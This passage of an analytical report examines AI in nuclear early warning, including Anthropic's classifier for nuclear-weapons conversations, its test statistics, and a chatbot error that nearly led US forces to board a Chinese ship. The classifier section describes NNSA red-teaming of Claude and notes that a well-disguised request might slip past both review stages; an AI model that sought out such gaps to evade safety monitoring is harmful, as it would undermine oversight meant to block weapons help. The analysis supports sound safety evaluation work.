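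In September 2025, Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Such evidence would be harder to find for countries that publish little about their forces. He thought indirect use, in the systems around nuclear command, was "all but certain". A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described AI as already entering nuclear work through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. These are supporting functions, so the two accounts are compatible. AI in these functions can still shape what a president believes about an attack, even if the warning system itself contains no AI.

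American commanders have spoken positively about AI but given few details. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AI would speed up decisions but remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has also said that AI will not replace people for key decisions. Correll thinks AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would, but says the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in adopting new technology. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that Correll listed AI alongside the modernization of nuclear command systems, which leaves open whether the two will be combined.

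### In use, in development and proposed

The current US warning system is semi-automated. Its software detects and tracks possible launches, and human operators interpret the results, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). In September 2025, a Space Force squadron in Colorado accepted new software for processing data from the missile-warning satellites. Space Operations Command says the software is faster, more accurate and more resistant to cyberattack. Conventional software can offer all three improvements, so they aren't evidence that the system uses a machine-learned detector.

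In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was still developing a machine-learning program for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The program uses features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. These features might distinguish debris from a missile, but they would have been much less useful in 1995, when the Norwegian research rocket matched a Trident missile in height and speed.

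Agahi also suggests that AI could examine sensor readings for patterns that reveal a faulty sensor. That would address only part of the historical problem, because in NORAD's four computer false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the sensors were working normally and the false data entered after them. An AI system that monitored only the sensors would not have found the fault, but its report that they were working and had detected no missiles would have been good evidence against an attack.

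The most ambitious published plan is still a proposal. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, gave firms until 24 September 2026 to offer AI software that turns scattered sensor data into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the aim as cutting through the confusion of missile defense.

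DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* sets out requirements for software that combines video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, and attributes events to particular actors or weapons. Each output should come with a confidence score, the reasoning behind it and the origin of the data. New data should reach the display within five seconds, ideally two. DIU also looks favorably on companies that can generate or use synthetic data (artificial examples) to evaluate threats.

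Faster displays would do little to prevent false alarms. In November 1979 officers had the false picture almost at once and spent the next several minutes checking it. Combining the data is also risky, because dual phenomenology works only if infrared and radar remain separate evidence. If one program merges them into a single score, an error in that program would be a common-cause failure. The requirement to show where data came from would help, as long as officers can still look at each source separately and have time to do so.

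DIU wants the alerts to support three workflows: one in which an analyst helps handle them, one in which a person supervises and can step in, and one that is automated. It also wants the software to link directly to automated command-and-control systems. A fully automated workflow would remove the step at which people caught NORAD's errors. However, the proposal covers space and missile threats in general, and DIU has not said it would use the automated option for nuclear warning.

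### A classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons

One learned detector for a nuclear threat is definitely in operation, but it looks for people using a chatbot to help build a weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile, and with the department's national laboratories. The detector classifies conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign. When Anthropic announced it, the detector was running on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental part of the company's safeguards.

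NNSA staff first spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of them. NNSA then drew up a list of indicators that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed sharing with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build a classifier that works in real time.

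Testing was harder because NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated more than 300 synthetic test prompts from examples supplied by NNSA, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these prompts, some harmful and others benign, through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

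In this preliminary testing, 96.2% of the classifier's labels were correct. It detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Anthropic thought this suggested that the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning".

It is unclear whether these results came from new prompts or from ones Anthropic had already used to guide the refinements. If it reused prompts, the results would tend to overstate how well the classifier does on new ones.

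### What about 80 benign prompts can show

Anthropic did not give the number of harmful and benign prompts, but the three percentages determine the proportions. If h is the harmful share, the overall accuracy is the detection rate on that share plus 100% on the rest:

$$0.948h + 1.000(1-h) = 0.962 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = \frac{0.038}{0.052} \approx 0.73$$

About 73% of the roughly 300 test prompts were therefore harmful, or about 220 harmful prompts and 80 benign ones. Because the published percentages are rounded, the harmful share could be from 71% to 75%.

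The rounding also limits the possible totals. For a test of more than 300 prompts, the smallest number of misses that fits all the figures is 12, out of about 230 harmful prompts. With those numbers, the 95% range for the true detection rate is about 91% to 97%, so the test measured detection fairly well, at least for prompts like these.

The evidence on false positives is much weaker. By the rule of three, no errors in 80 trials gives a 95% upper bound on the false positive rate of 3/80, or just under 4%. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 30 benign nuclear conversations would still have had about a 7% chance of making no errors in this test.

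A 4% false positive rate might be tolerable if most conversations were harmful, as in the test. In real use, nearly all of them are benign. Anthropic calls nuclear conversations "rare but high-stakes" but has not published how many are harmful. Suppose it is 1 conversation in 100,000. Ten million conversations would then include 100 harmful ones, of which the classifier would flag about 95. The predictive value depends almost entirely on the false positive rate:

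| Assumed false positive rate | False flags in 10 million conversations | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | About 400,000 | 0.02%, or 1 flag in 4,200 |
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | About 100 | 49% |

All four rates are consistent with finding no errors in 80 benign prompts. To show by the same method that the error rate is below 0.001%, Anthropic would need to test about 300,000 benign prompts without an error.

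The true rate may be far lower than 4%. The benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, such as reactors or medical isotopes, which a nuclear classifier might confuse with weapons work. Most Claude users ask about other things, and a request for a recipe is very unlikely to set off the classifier.

Suppose that only one conversation in 1,000 concerns anything nuclear and that the classifier never flags the others. Ten million conversations then contain 10,000 nuclear ones, including the same 100 harmful ones. A 4% false positive rate on the 9,900 benign nuclear conversations would produce only about 400 false flags, and the predictive value would be 19% instead of 0.02%. Both calculations use the same test result and differ only in which conversations the 4% applies to, so a false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing what was in the benign sample.

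The 96% accuracy is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. If 1 in 100,000 conversations were harmful, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate but would miss every harmful conversation.

### False flags after events in the Middle East

The classifier produced false positives once it was running on real conversations. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some harmless discussions of the news as concerning.

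This is distribution shift, in which the data a detector processes in use differs from the data developers built it on. The test prompts were clearly harmful or clearly benign, whereas Anthropic found the real traffic "more complex and surprising". News can also lower the predictive value without any change in the classifier. If a crisis makes ten times as many people ask innocent questions about nuclear weapons while the number of would-be weapon builders stays the same, there will be about ten times as many false flags for every true one.

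Anthropic caught the mistakes in a second stage of review using hierarchical summarization, a method that examines multiple flagged conversations together. The added context showed that the exchanges were harmless discussions of current events.

When the first stage raises a false alarm, waiting for the second does little harm, since a flagged conversation can wait. But the second stage is a less independent check on the first than radar is on an infrared satellite, because both stages work from what users wrote and a well-disguised request might mislead both. The review also can't recover harmful conversations that the classifier missed, because it covers only flagged ones. Anthropic has not given error rates for the second stage, so readers can't calculate the predictive value after both.

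Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught concerning content in use. In its example, the company's own red teamers were sending deliberately harmful prompts without knowing that the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the original test because the testers were not writing prompts with the classifier in mind. However, they were still imitating misuse, and Anthropic does not say how many of their prompts the classifier missed. FedScoop reports that the company considers the tool to be performing well in use, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to check without that number.

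### How a chatbot's error sent aircraft into the air

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. An analyst had produced the report with the help of AI. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The report led the military to prepare an armed operation against a nuclear-armed country's ship, although it did not warn of an attack, as the missile alarms had.

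Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst in the US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the mistake, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

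The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The report added no evidence about the cargo, but its format made the error harder to recognize. Someone reading a chatbot's answer knows where it came from and may be cautious, whereas the report looked like the work of analysts who had weighed their sources. The KGB's London station created a similar problem in 1984, when its cables to Moscow left out that an "important" item came from a newspaper.

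The military then prepared to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's report, in which two of the four people CNN spoke to said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and one other person said military planes were in the air.

Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report and the intelligence behind it. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the interception. The ship continued on its commercial voyage.

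The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering the error. This probably misreads CNN, which wrote that officials "dug deeper" into a report that such an analyst had put together. If CNN is right, people other than the report's author caught the error by going back to the evidence.

Officials also had more time than a missile warning allows. A cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean, so they could have postponed the boarding for hours with little downside if they had doubts. Even so, they apparently made this check only after the aircraft had taken off.

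### Why the analyst may have missed it

Research on how people use chatbots offers one possible explanation. In a study published in January, researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using large language models spent less and less time checking the results or applying their own judgment (described in Defense One, 2026). Some relied on the AI's answer even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this strong form of automation bias "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper from February found that flattery from chatbots can give users false confidence in what they already believe.

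Neither study was about this analyst, who may have been in a hurry or unable to check a manifest. The second finding would apply only if the analyst already suspected the ship, and CNN's account doesn't establish that. But an analyst looking into a ship's cargo in wartime may well have already been suspicious, and the chatbot's answer would then have seemed to confirm the suspicion.

Better training for the analyst would address only part of the problem. The commanders who received the report apparently could not tell from its format that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. In 2025, Shanahan had recommended that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A similar rule for ordinary intelligence reports might have prompted someone to examine the evidence before aircraft took off, though it would not have corrected the error about the cargo.

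### What remains unknown about the ship

The whole account rests on CNN's four anonymous sources. Several other outlets carried the story, but they were repeating CNN and so do not corroborate it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had no immediate comment. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN.

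CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying and did not report where it was going. Without knowing the cargo, outsiders can't tell how the chatbot went wrong. The Maritime Executive says the chatbot made up its conclusion, but it could also have misread a real document or confused two similar items. Misjudging industrial equipment that has both civilian and nuclear uses would be understandable, and much easier to excuse than inventing an item. It is also unclear what made officials look again, so outsiders can't judge whether a required check worked or someone happened to be suspicious.

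One source said that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war". The second claim is less certain than the first. If US forces had boarded the ship, they might have found ordinary cargo and let it go, and Beijing might have protested furiously. A fight during the boarding would have been more dangerous, and nobody can say how China would have responded. The episode was a near miss in that it moved armed forces toward a confrontation by mistake, but there is no evidence that nuclear forces on either side reacted.

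CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before. The Pentagon's principles require its AI systems to be traceable and reliable, but different parts of the military use different tools under different safety rules, with no common standard for checking what AI produces. Use is growing quickly. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to give the department's three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models at every level of classification.

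An error rate that was tolerable for a few hundred users could regularly produce false reports at that scale. If one query in 100,000 led to a serious false report, and analysts made 10,000 queries a day, there would be one such report every ten days on average. Both numbers are invented because the military has published neither. NORAD's error rate was also unavailable before June 1980, because until then NORAD kept no record of how often its computers sent out false data.

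## How often a learned detector's alarms would be true

No learned detector has a public record of watching for nuclear missile attacks, so any estimate of such a detector's predictive value (the share of its alarms that would be true) has to start from assumptions. The example in this section uses three.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack in a year | 1 in 1,000 | Assumption |
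| Sensitivity | 99% | Assumption |
| Serious false alarms | 2.7 a year | NORAD's threat assessment conferences, January 1979 to June 1980 |

NORAD's rate comes from an unusually bad period, so it is a starting point and not a forecast for a new detector.

### An ordinary year

With these inputs the detector raises an average of 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 true alarms a year and 2.7 false ones:

$$\text{predictive value} = \frac{0.00099}{0.00099 + 2.7} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}700}$$

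An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would be right 99.96% of the time. A detector that never missed an attack would raise only 1% more true alarms, so the share of alarms that are true depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate.

An alarm is more likely to be true than false only if false alarms are rarer than true ones, which means fewer than one in about 1,000 years. A year has 525,600 minutes, so a detector that makes one decision a minute would need a false positive rate below about 2 in a billion. For nine in ten alarms to be true, false alarms would have to occur less than once in 9,000 years.

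An alarm with a 1 in 2,700 chance of being true still carries a lot of information. The chance of an attack starting in any particular ten minutes is about 1 in 53 million before the alarm, so the alarm multiplies that chance by about 19,000. With ten minutes as the unit of observation, the Patriot batteries in 2003 had a similar likelihood ratio, but 82% of the targets they engaged were genuine because the base rate was much higher.

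### A week of crisis

Now suppose that relations have become so bad that the chance of an attack within a week is 1%, which is about 500 times the chance in an ordinary week. If the detector performs as before, it raises an average of 2.7 × 7/365 = 0.052 false alarms that week and 0.0099 true ones:

$$\frac{0.0099}{0.0099 + 0.052} \approx 16\%$$

Leaders could not safely ignore a 16% chance of attack, but the alarm would still be false about five times in six. Under the crisis rule that Blair described, NORAD could still have reported it with high confidence, because intelligence pointing to war counted as one of the two confirmations required. In this example, that intelligence is already the reason for the 1% estimate, so counting it as a confirmation would use the same evidence twice.

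The 16% figure also depends on false alarms staying as rare in a crisis as in peacetime, which is optimistic. Both sides move aircraft, submarines and missiles during a crisis, so there is more real activity to misread. Commanders may lower the threshold for an alarm, or treat a broken sensor as sabotage. A learned detector would also face distribution shift if its developers had trained it mainly on peacetime readings.

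Officers may have less time to clear up each alarm, too. In the crisis model of Barrett and colleagues, American leaders who are prepared to act on one type of sensor have about 20 minutes to decide for a land-based missile but only about three and a quarter for one from a submarine. If display conferences last 3.5 minutes on average, with exponentially distributed lengths, the share still unresolved after *w* minutes is

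$$e^{-w/3.5}$$

which is 0.3% for the land-based missile and 40% for the submarine missile. NORAD held about five display conferences a week on possible threats in 1983. If half of them had involved apparent submarine missiles, roughly one a week would have outlasted the time available. Counting these as serious false alarms, as the model does, would cut the predictive value in the crisis week from 16% to about 1%.

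Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's data to estimate that if the superpowers were ready to launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. If such a crisis lasts 30 days, the rate is 8.4 such alarms a year, about three times the rate in this example, and the predictive value in the crisis week falls to about 6%. Their estimate is more useful for understanding how pressure on leaders could build than as a probability of war.

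### What a second sensor adds

Suppose an infrared satellite and a radar each raise one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. If the two are independent, their alarms overlap only when the second starts within ten minutes before or after the first, a window of 20 minutes. The rate of such coincidences is

$$1 \times 1 \times \frac{20}{525{,}600} \approx 0.000038 \text{ a year}$$

or about one in 26,000 years. Marsh's figure of 19,467 years came from similar reasoning with slightly different inputs.

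Suppose that 1% of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that triggers both sensors at once. These joint false alarms occur once a century, more than 250 times as often as false alarms that coincide by chance. The table uses the same 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of attack and a 99% chance that each sensor, independently of the other, detects an attack.

| Arrangement | False alarms | Predictive value |
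|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 a year | 0.1% |
| Two sensors, fully independent | 1 in 26,000 years | 96% |
| Two sensors, 0.1% of false alarms shared | 1 in about 960 years | 49% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | 1 in about 100 years | 9% |

Even if 1% of faults are shared, the second sensor makes an alarm about 90 times as likely to be true. But once engineers have a second sensor, they gain far more by finding the shared faults than by making either sensor more accurate. If they halved the independent false alarms in the last row and left the shared ones alone, the predictive value would hardly change.

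Marsh also required the two sensors to roughly agree on where the missile came from and where it would land. That makes a coincidence even less likely to be mistaken for an attack, but it offers little protection against a fault that puts the same nonexistent missile into both data streams.

Nobody outside the military can say whether 1% is too high or too low. By the rule of three, showing that the share is below 1% would take about 300 false alarms, none of them from a shared cause. The published histories describe sixteen. NORAD has had many more minor alarms but has not published a breakdown of their causes.

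Two sensors of the same type can also check each other to some extent. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on nuclear weapons, argues that a second satellite's view of the same heat signature is valuable for eliminating false alarms. A second view should work well against reflected sunlight, which depends on the viewing angle, but less well against an error in software that processes both satellites' data.

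### One model for all the sensors

A learned detector could combine the satellite and radar data into a single score. If that score were computed from the exact probability of every combination of readings with and without an attack, no other rule, including one that requires both sensors to agree, would catch more attacks for the same number of false alarms. Combining the data also reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and can keep the system working when a sensor fails.

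No one has readings from a real attack to learn those probabilities from. Extra sensors also don't protect against the model's own errors, which are common-cause failures. If the model raises one false alarm a year, the chance that an alarm in an ordinary year is true is 0.1%, the same as for a single sensor.

A fused score can also hide a disagreement between sensors that would have stopped an alarm. Suppose the model treats an infrared reading as a million times as likely during an attack as otherwise, and a blank radar screen as 50 times as likely when there is no attack. Together they give a likelihood ratio of 20,000 in favor of an attack. A rule that required both sensors to report a missile would have produced no alarm. The fused score is the better guide if the figure of a million is right, but that figure might be badly wrong for an unusual reflection of sunlight.

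Combining many weak signs creates a further problem, because some of them will always coincide. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) considers a system that checks each person for 1,000 attributes and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵, but because any 15 count, the system would flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million.

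The same reasoning applies to the 292 signs of war on the Soviet list of 1986. Suppose each sign is present for innocent reasons on 1% of days, independently of the others. Ten signs named in advance would almost never all appear on the same day, but some ten or more of the 292 would appear together about once every three years. Pollanen finds that correlation makes such failures more likely. Real signs of war are correlated, because one military exercise can produce several of them.

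The Jamestown Foundation reports that several studies by researchers linked to the Chinese military combine measurements from different sensors into one output for detecting ballistic missiles, some of them with machine learning. It warns that a combined output can make it hard to trace a detection to a particular type of sensor, and that officers under time pressure may rely on it instead of waiting for two separate assessments. Published research is weak evidence about secret procedures, so China may still require two assessments.

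According to the Jamestown Foundation, using the fused output only as advice, or running a separate algorithm for each type of sensor, would suggest that China keeps such a check. Separate algorithms would help only if their errors were independent. If engineers trained both on the same simulation of an attack, a mistake in the simulation could cause errors in both.

### Where to set the threshold

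The predictive value doesn't determine what to do about an alarm. That also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would cause. Let *C_F* be the harm from acting when there is no attack, and *C_M* the harm from failing to act when there is one. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm})}{P(\text{no attack} \mid \text{alarm})} > \frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

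By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio of the evidence must therefore exceed *C_F/C_M* times the prior odds against an attack. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* derives a test of this kind for decisions about war.

Starting bomber engines by mistake does little harm. If failing to start them in a real attack would be 10,000 times as harmful, crews should start them whenever the chance of attack exceeds about 1 in 10,000. Even an ordinary-year alarm in the example, with a 1 in 2,700 chance of being real, meets that threshold. The threshold for launching missiles is much higher. It is 50% if a mistaken launch is as harmful as a failure to respond, and 99% if it is 100 times as harmful. The crisis alarm, with a 16% chance of being real, meets neither. To justify a launch on the ordinary-year alarm, a leader would have to think that failing to respond to an attack was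 about 2,700 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake.

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, has studied these trade-offs since the 1980s. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four American policies: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. For each, they proposed a way to calculate the probability of an accidental strike and the probability of being unable to respond because the command system had failed or an attack had destroyed part of the forces. Launching earlier gives an attack less time to destroy the forces, but it also leaves less time to discover that the alarm is false.

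*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats the chance of attack as a degree of belief that changes with each radar or satellite signal. It notes that these probabilities may rest on so little evidence that they are "fuzzy", and asks how much this should matter when a mistake could lead to an accidental nuclear attack.

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, added time to the calculation. In their model, an intelligence analyst updates the probabilities after each signal, then either waits for more information or issues one of several types of alert, each with its own cost and minimum lead time. The model also allows for signals that depend on one another, for instance because they come from the same unreliable source. They applied it to the days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 and found that the Japanese fleet's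 radio silence was quite informative, though people misinterpreted it at the time. The various possible attacks were fairly unlikely, but the consequences were serious enough that a warning could have been valuable.

In the crisis example, a short wait can make the alarm much easier to judge. Suppose the alarm, which has a 16% chance of being true, came from a satellite, and that within minutes a radar should detect a real attack 99% of the time. If the radar shows nothing, the chance of attack falls to about 0.2%. If it shows a missile, and 1% of the satellite's false alarms have a cause that also makes the radar show one, the chance rises to about 95%.

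The right threshold also depends on the political situation. If a false alarm and a missed attack are treated as equally bad, evidence from a ten-minute period needs a likelihood ratio of about 53 million to justify an alarm in an ordinary year, but only about 100,000 in the crisis week. A fixed threshold would be too low in peacetime or too high in a crisis. If operators lower the threshold as tension rises, they will get more false alarms when leaders are most inclined to believe them.

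Blair was concerned with the same interaction between warnings and expectations. In *The Effects of Warning on Strategic Stability*, Blair and Steinbruner (1991) pointed out that safety standards developed for improbable disasters such as a reactor meltdown had been applied to nuclear forces only in peacetime operations, not in an advanced crisis. The gap matters in this example because the detector's alarms are hundreds of times as likely to be true in the crisis week, so leaders have more reason to act on them and less reason to assume a fault.

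Countries may also weigh the two errors differently. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which the Jamestown Foundation cites, found that the writers worried mainly about missed detections, unlike American military analysts. An engineer with that priority would set a lower threshold for the same detector.

### The case that AI would reduce false alarms

The strongest reply to these calculations is that a learned detector might have far fewer false alarms than NORAD had in 1979 and 1980. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarizes the argument that AI could make warnings more accurate and timely, giving leaders more time to think. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) reports that developers are already exploring AI to tell real threats from space debris and solar reflections, and that the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI algorithms to pick out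 missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Both debris and reflections have caused serious false alarms.

If sensitivity stays at 99%, the benefit looks like this:

| Cut in false alarms | Predictive value, ordinary year | Predictive value, crisis week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04% | 16% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 66% |
| 99% | 3.5% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 27% | 99.5% |

A 90% cut in false alarms would make most alarms true in the crisis week. In ordinary years more than 99% of alarms would still be false, but they would come only about once every four years, leaving fewer occasions for a mistake.

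The realistic size of the cut depends partly on where the errors arise. The rate of 2.7 a year is based on four threat assessment conferences, two of which followed false data that entered the system after the sensors. A classifier that only interpreted sensor readings could therefore have halved the rate at best. A learned detector also adds software that can fail in its own ways.

Learned detectors for rare threats have already been studied in computer security. Stefan Axelsson described the base-rate problem for intrusion detectors in a 2000 paper. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that machine learning had improved only slightly on the methods of that time. Most detectors still wrongly flagged around one harmless event in a hundred, and the rare exception one in a thousand. Current models may do much better, and a rocket plume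 is a more distinctive signal than a suspicious computer command. But the missile detector needs a false-alarm rate of 2 in a billion per minute, so even a thousandfold improvement on one in a thousand would fall well short.

Security teams can also tolerate errors that missile officers can't. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a malicious-command detector that produced far more false positives than its developers had expected, which they traced to the base rate. They preferred to keep the false positives and let analysts sift through them, since a stricter model might miss real attacks. That is sensible when false positives only take up analysts' time and the analysts have enough of it. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends that developers report precision, another name for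 predictive value, together with sensitivity, and discuss false positives in relation to the base rate. The same information would make claims about a missile detector much easier to judge.

Halving the number of false alarms may also reduce the danger by less than half. When Barrett and colleagues lowered the false alarm rate in their model, the estimated risk of war fell by a smaller proportion. This is partly because they use the number of false alarms that officers have already dismissed to estimate how readily officers would pass one up to the president. With fewer past alarms, there is less evidence that officers would dismiss the next one. Real officers might also become more likely to believe an alarm, since they would have good reason to trust a detector that is seldom wrong and less practice in catching its mistakes. If false alarms became ten times rarer and officers ten times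 as likely to believe each one, they would believe as many false alarms as before.

Greater speed could have a similar effect. Hays warns that automating the process to make it faster may bypass the sensors needed to corroborate a first report, and recommends putting resilience and redundancy ahead of speed. A detector that saves three minutes gives officers more time to check the report only if the procedure doesn't also move the decision earlier.

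### If the base rate is wrong

The yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is a guess, and other figures would be reasonable. Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly chance that either the United States or Russia would launch because of a mistaken warning. Their median was 0.9%, their mean 2%, and their 90% range 0.02% to 7%. If half of these launches were Russian, the yearly chance of an attack on the United States from mistaken warnings alone would be between 0.01% and 3.5%. An alarm in an ordinary year would then have between a 1 in 27,000 and about a 1 in 80 chance of being true. The upper end probably overstates the danger, since their model uses a high probability that leaders would launch after a serious false alarm.

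A low estimate is not necessarily the safe choice when the base rate is uncertain. Suppose the true yearly chance is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 200, close to half the higher figure, and an alarm has about a 1 in 540 chance of being true. This partly answers Paté-Cornell's question about fuzzy probabilities, because an immediate decision should rest on the average, which is determined mostly by the more dangerous possibilities.

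In an ordinary year, most alarms would be false even if the estimated base rate of attacks were wrong by a factor of ten or more. With 2.7 false alarms a year, most alarms would be true only if attacks were about as frequent. This conclusion is much less secure in a crisis. A leader who puts the chance of attack that week at 1% should give the alarm a 16% chance of being true, while one who puts it at 5% should give it about 49%. No one can check which estimate is right, and the history of VRYAN shows how a government can raise its own estimate by collecting reports that contain no real evidence.

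### The cost of missing an attack

*Bolt Out of the Blue*, a War on the Rocks commentary on attack warning, argues that the American nuclear establishment has come to treat a surprise first strike with "lasting disdain". It cites complacency in operator training and calls for operators to train for real surprise. The predictive value of 1 in 2,700 could encourage this attitude if officers took it as a reason to stop checking alarms.

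Raising the threshold also makes the detector miss more attacks. In the example, a detector with 99% sensitivity misses an attack about once in 100,000 years. If a stricter threshold reduced sensitivity to 90%, it would miss one about every 10,000 years. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many false alarms the change prevents and how much harm a missed attack would do. A better detector, or a second independent sensor, can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. Marsh wrote that reducing one type of error must increase the other, but this applies only to moving the threshold on a given detector.

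Waiting for a second sensor to confirm an alarm also takes time. Marsh calculated that for a land-based missile, a president who waited would have about 17.5 minutes to decide, instead of 20.5. For a submarine missile, the president would have at most 2.5 minutes after confirmation, and none in the slower case. Waiting therefore makes little difference in an attack with land-based missiles, but in a submarine attack it could mean giving up the option to launch before the missiles land.

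How serious that loss is depends on which forces would survive. If submarines at sea could still retaliate, missing the chance to launch early would not leave the country defenseless, so *C_M* for an immediate launch is much smaller than the harm from the attack itself. The warning would still help get bombers off the ground and leaders to safety. For a country whose missiles are nearly all vulnerable on land, *C_M* is larger and the temptation to act on a single sensor is stronger.

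Governments can also make it safer to wait before responding to an alarm. Barrett and colleagues modeled what would happen if the United States and Russia credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, so that a submarine missile would take as long to arrive as a land-based one. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a mistaken launch fell from 0.9% to 0.3%. The number of false alarms in the model stayed the same, but officers had more time to resolve each one.

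## What can and cannot be calibrated in an attack detector

Checking a detector's calibration requires known outcomes. Engineers can calibrate a launch detector because rocket launches provide thousands of these every year. Nobody can check in the same way whether a stated "90% chance of attack" should be 90%, 9% or 0.09%, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack.

### Thousands of launches and no attacks

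US sensors detected and tracked more than 6,000 missile launches worldwide in 2025, according to Senate testimony by the general who leads US Space Command (Whiting, 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*). Russia's defense ministry said its own sensors had detected more than 1,300 missiles and space rockets by early October of that year, according to the news site www1.ru (2025). Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* counts 329 attempts to reach orbit in 2025, the most in any year so far.

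Harmless examples are plentiful too. The current US warning satellites supply data on thousands of non-missile events a year, including explosions, fires and plane crashes, according to CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*. Engineers can usually identify these events from other evidence, since a wildfire is still burning the next day and most countries announce their space launches. Announced launches are especially useful because engineers can also use them to find launches that a detector missed.

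| Question | Real examples to check against | Can engineers calibrate the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Was it a launch? | Thousands a year | Yes |
| Where will it land? | Many a year, since every tracked missile lands somewhere | Yes, for familiar types of missile |
| Is it part of a conventional missile attack? | Hundreds of missiles in recent wars | Partly, for the countries and missiles involved |
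| Is it part of a nuclear attack? | None | No |

The third row is the closest available substitute for the fourth. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in salvos during its 12-day war with Israel in 2025, and a detector could be trained on those salvos to recognize many simultaneous launches. But the salvos provide almost no evidence about how often a Russian or Chinese leader would order a nuclear attack, and a missile's exhaust plume doesn't reveal what kind of warhead it carries.

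Years without an attack can show that a detector's stated probability is too high, but not that it is too low. If a detector had put the chance of attack at 1 in 1,000 every day since 1970, it would have predicted about 20 attacks by now, so its estimate would clearly be too high. A daily estimate of 1 in 100,000 would have predicted 0.2 attacks, and 1 in 10 million would have predicted 0.002. The absence of attacks is consistent with both of these estimates, although they differ by a factor of 100.

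### How a low average error hides a dangerous one

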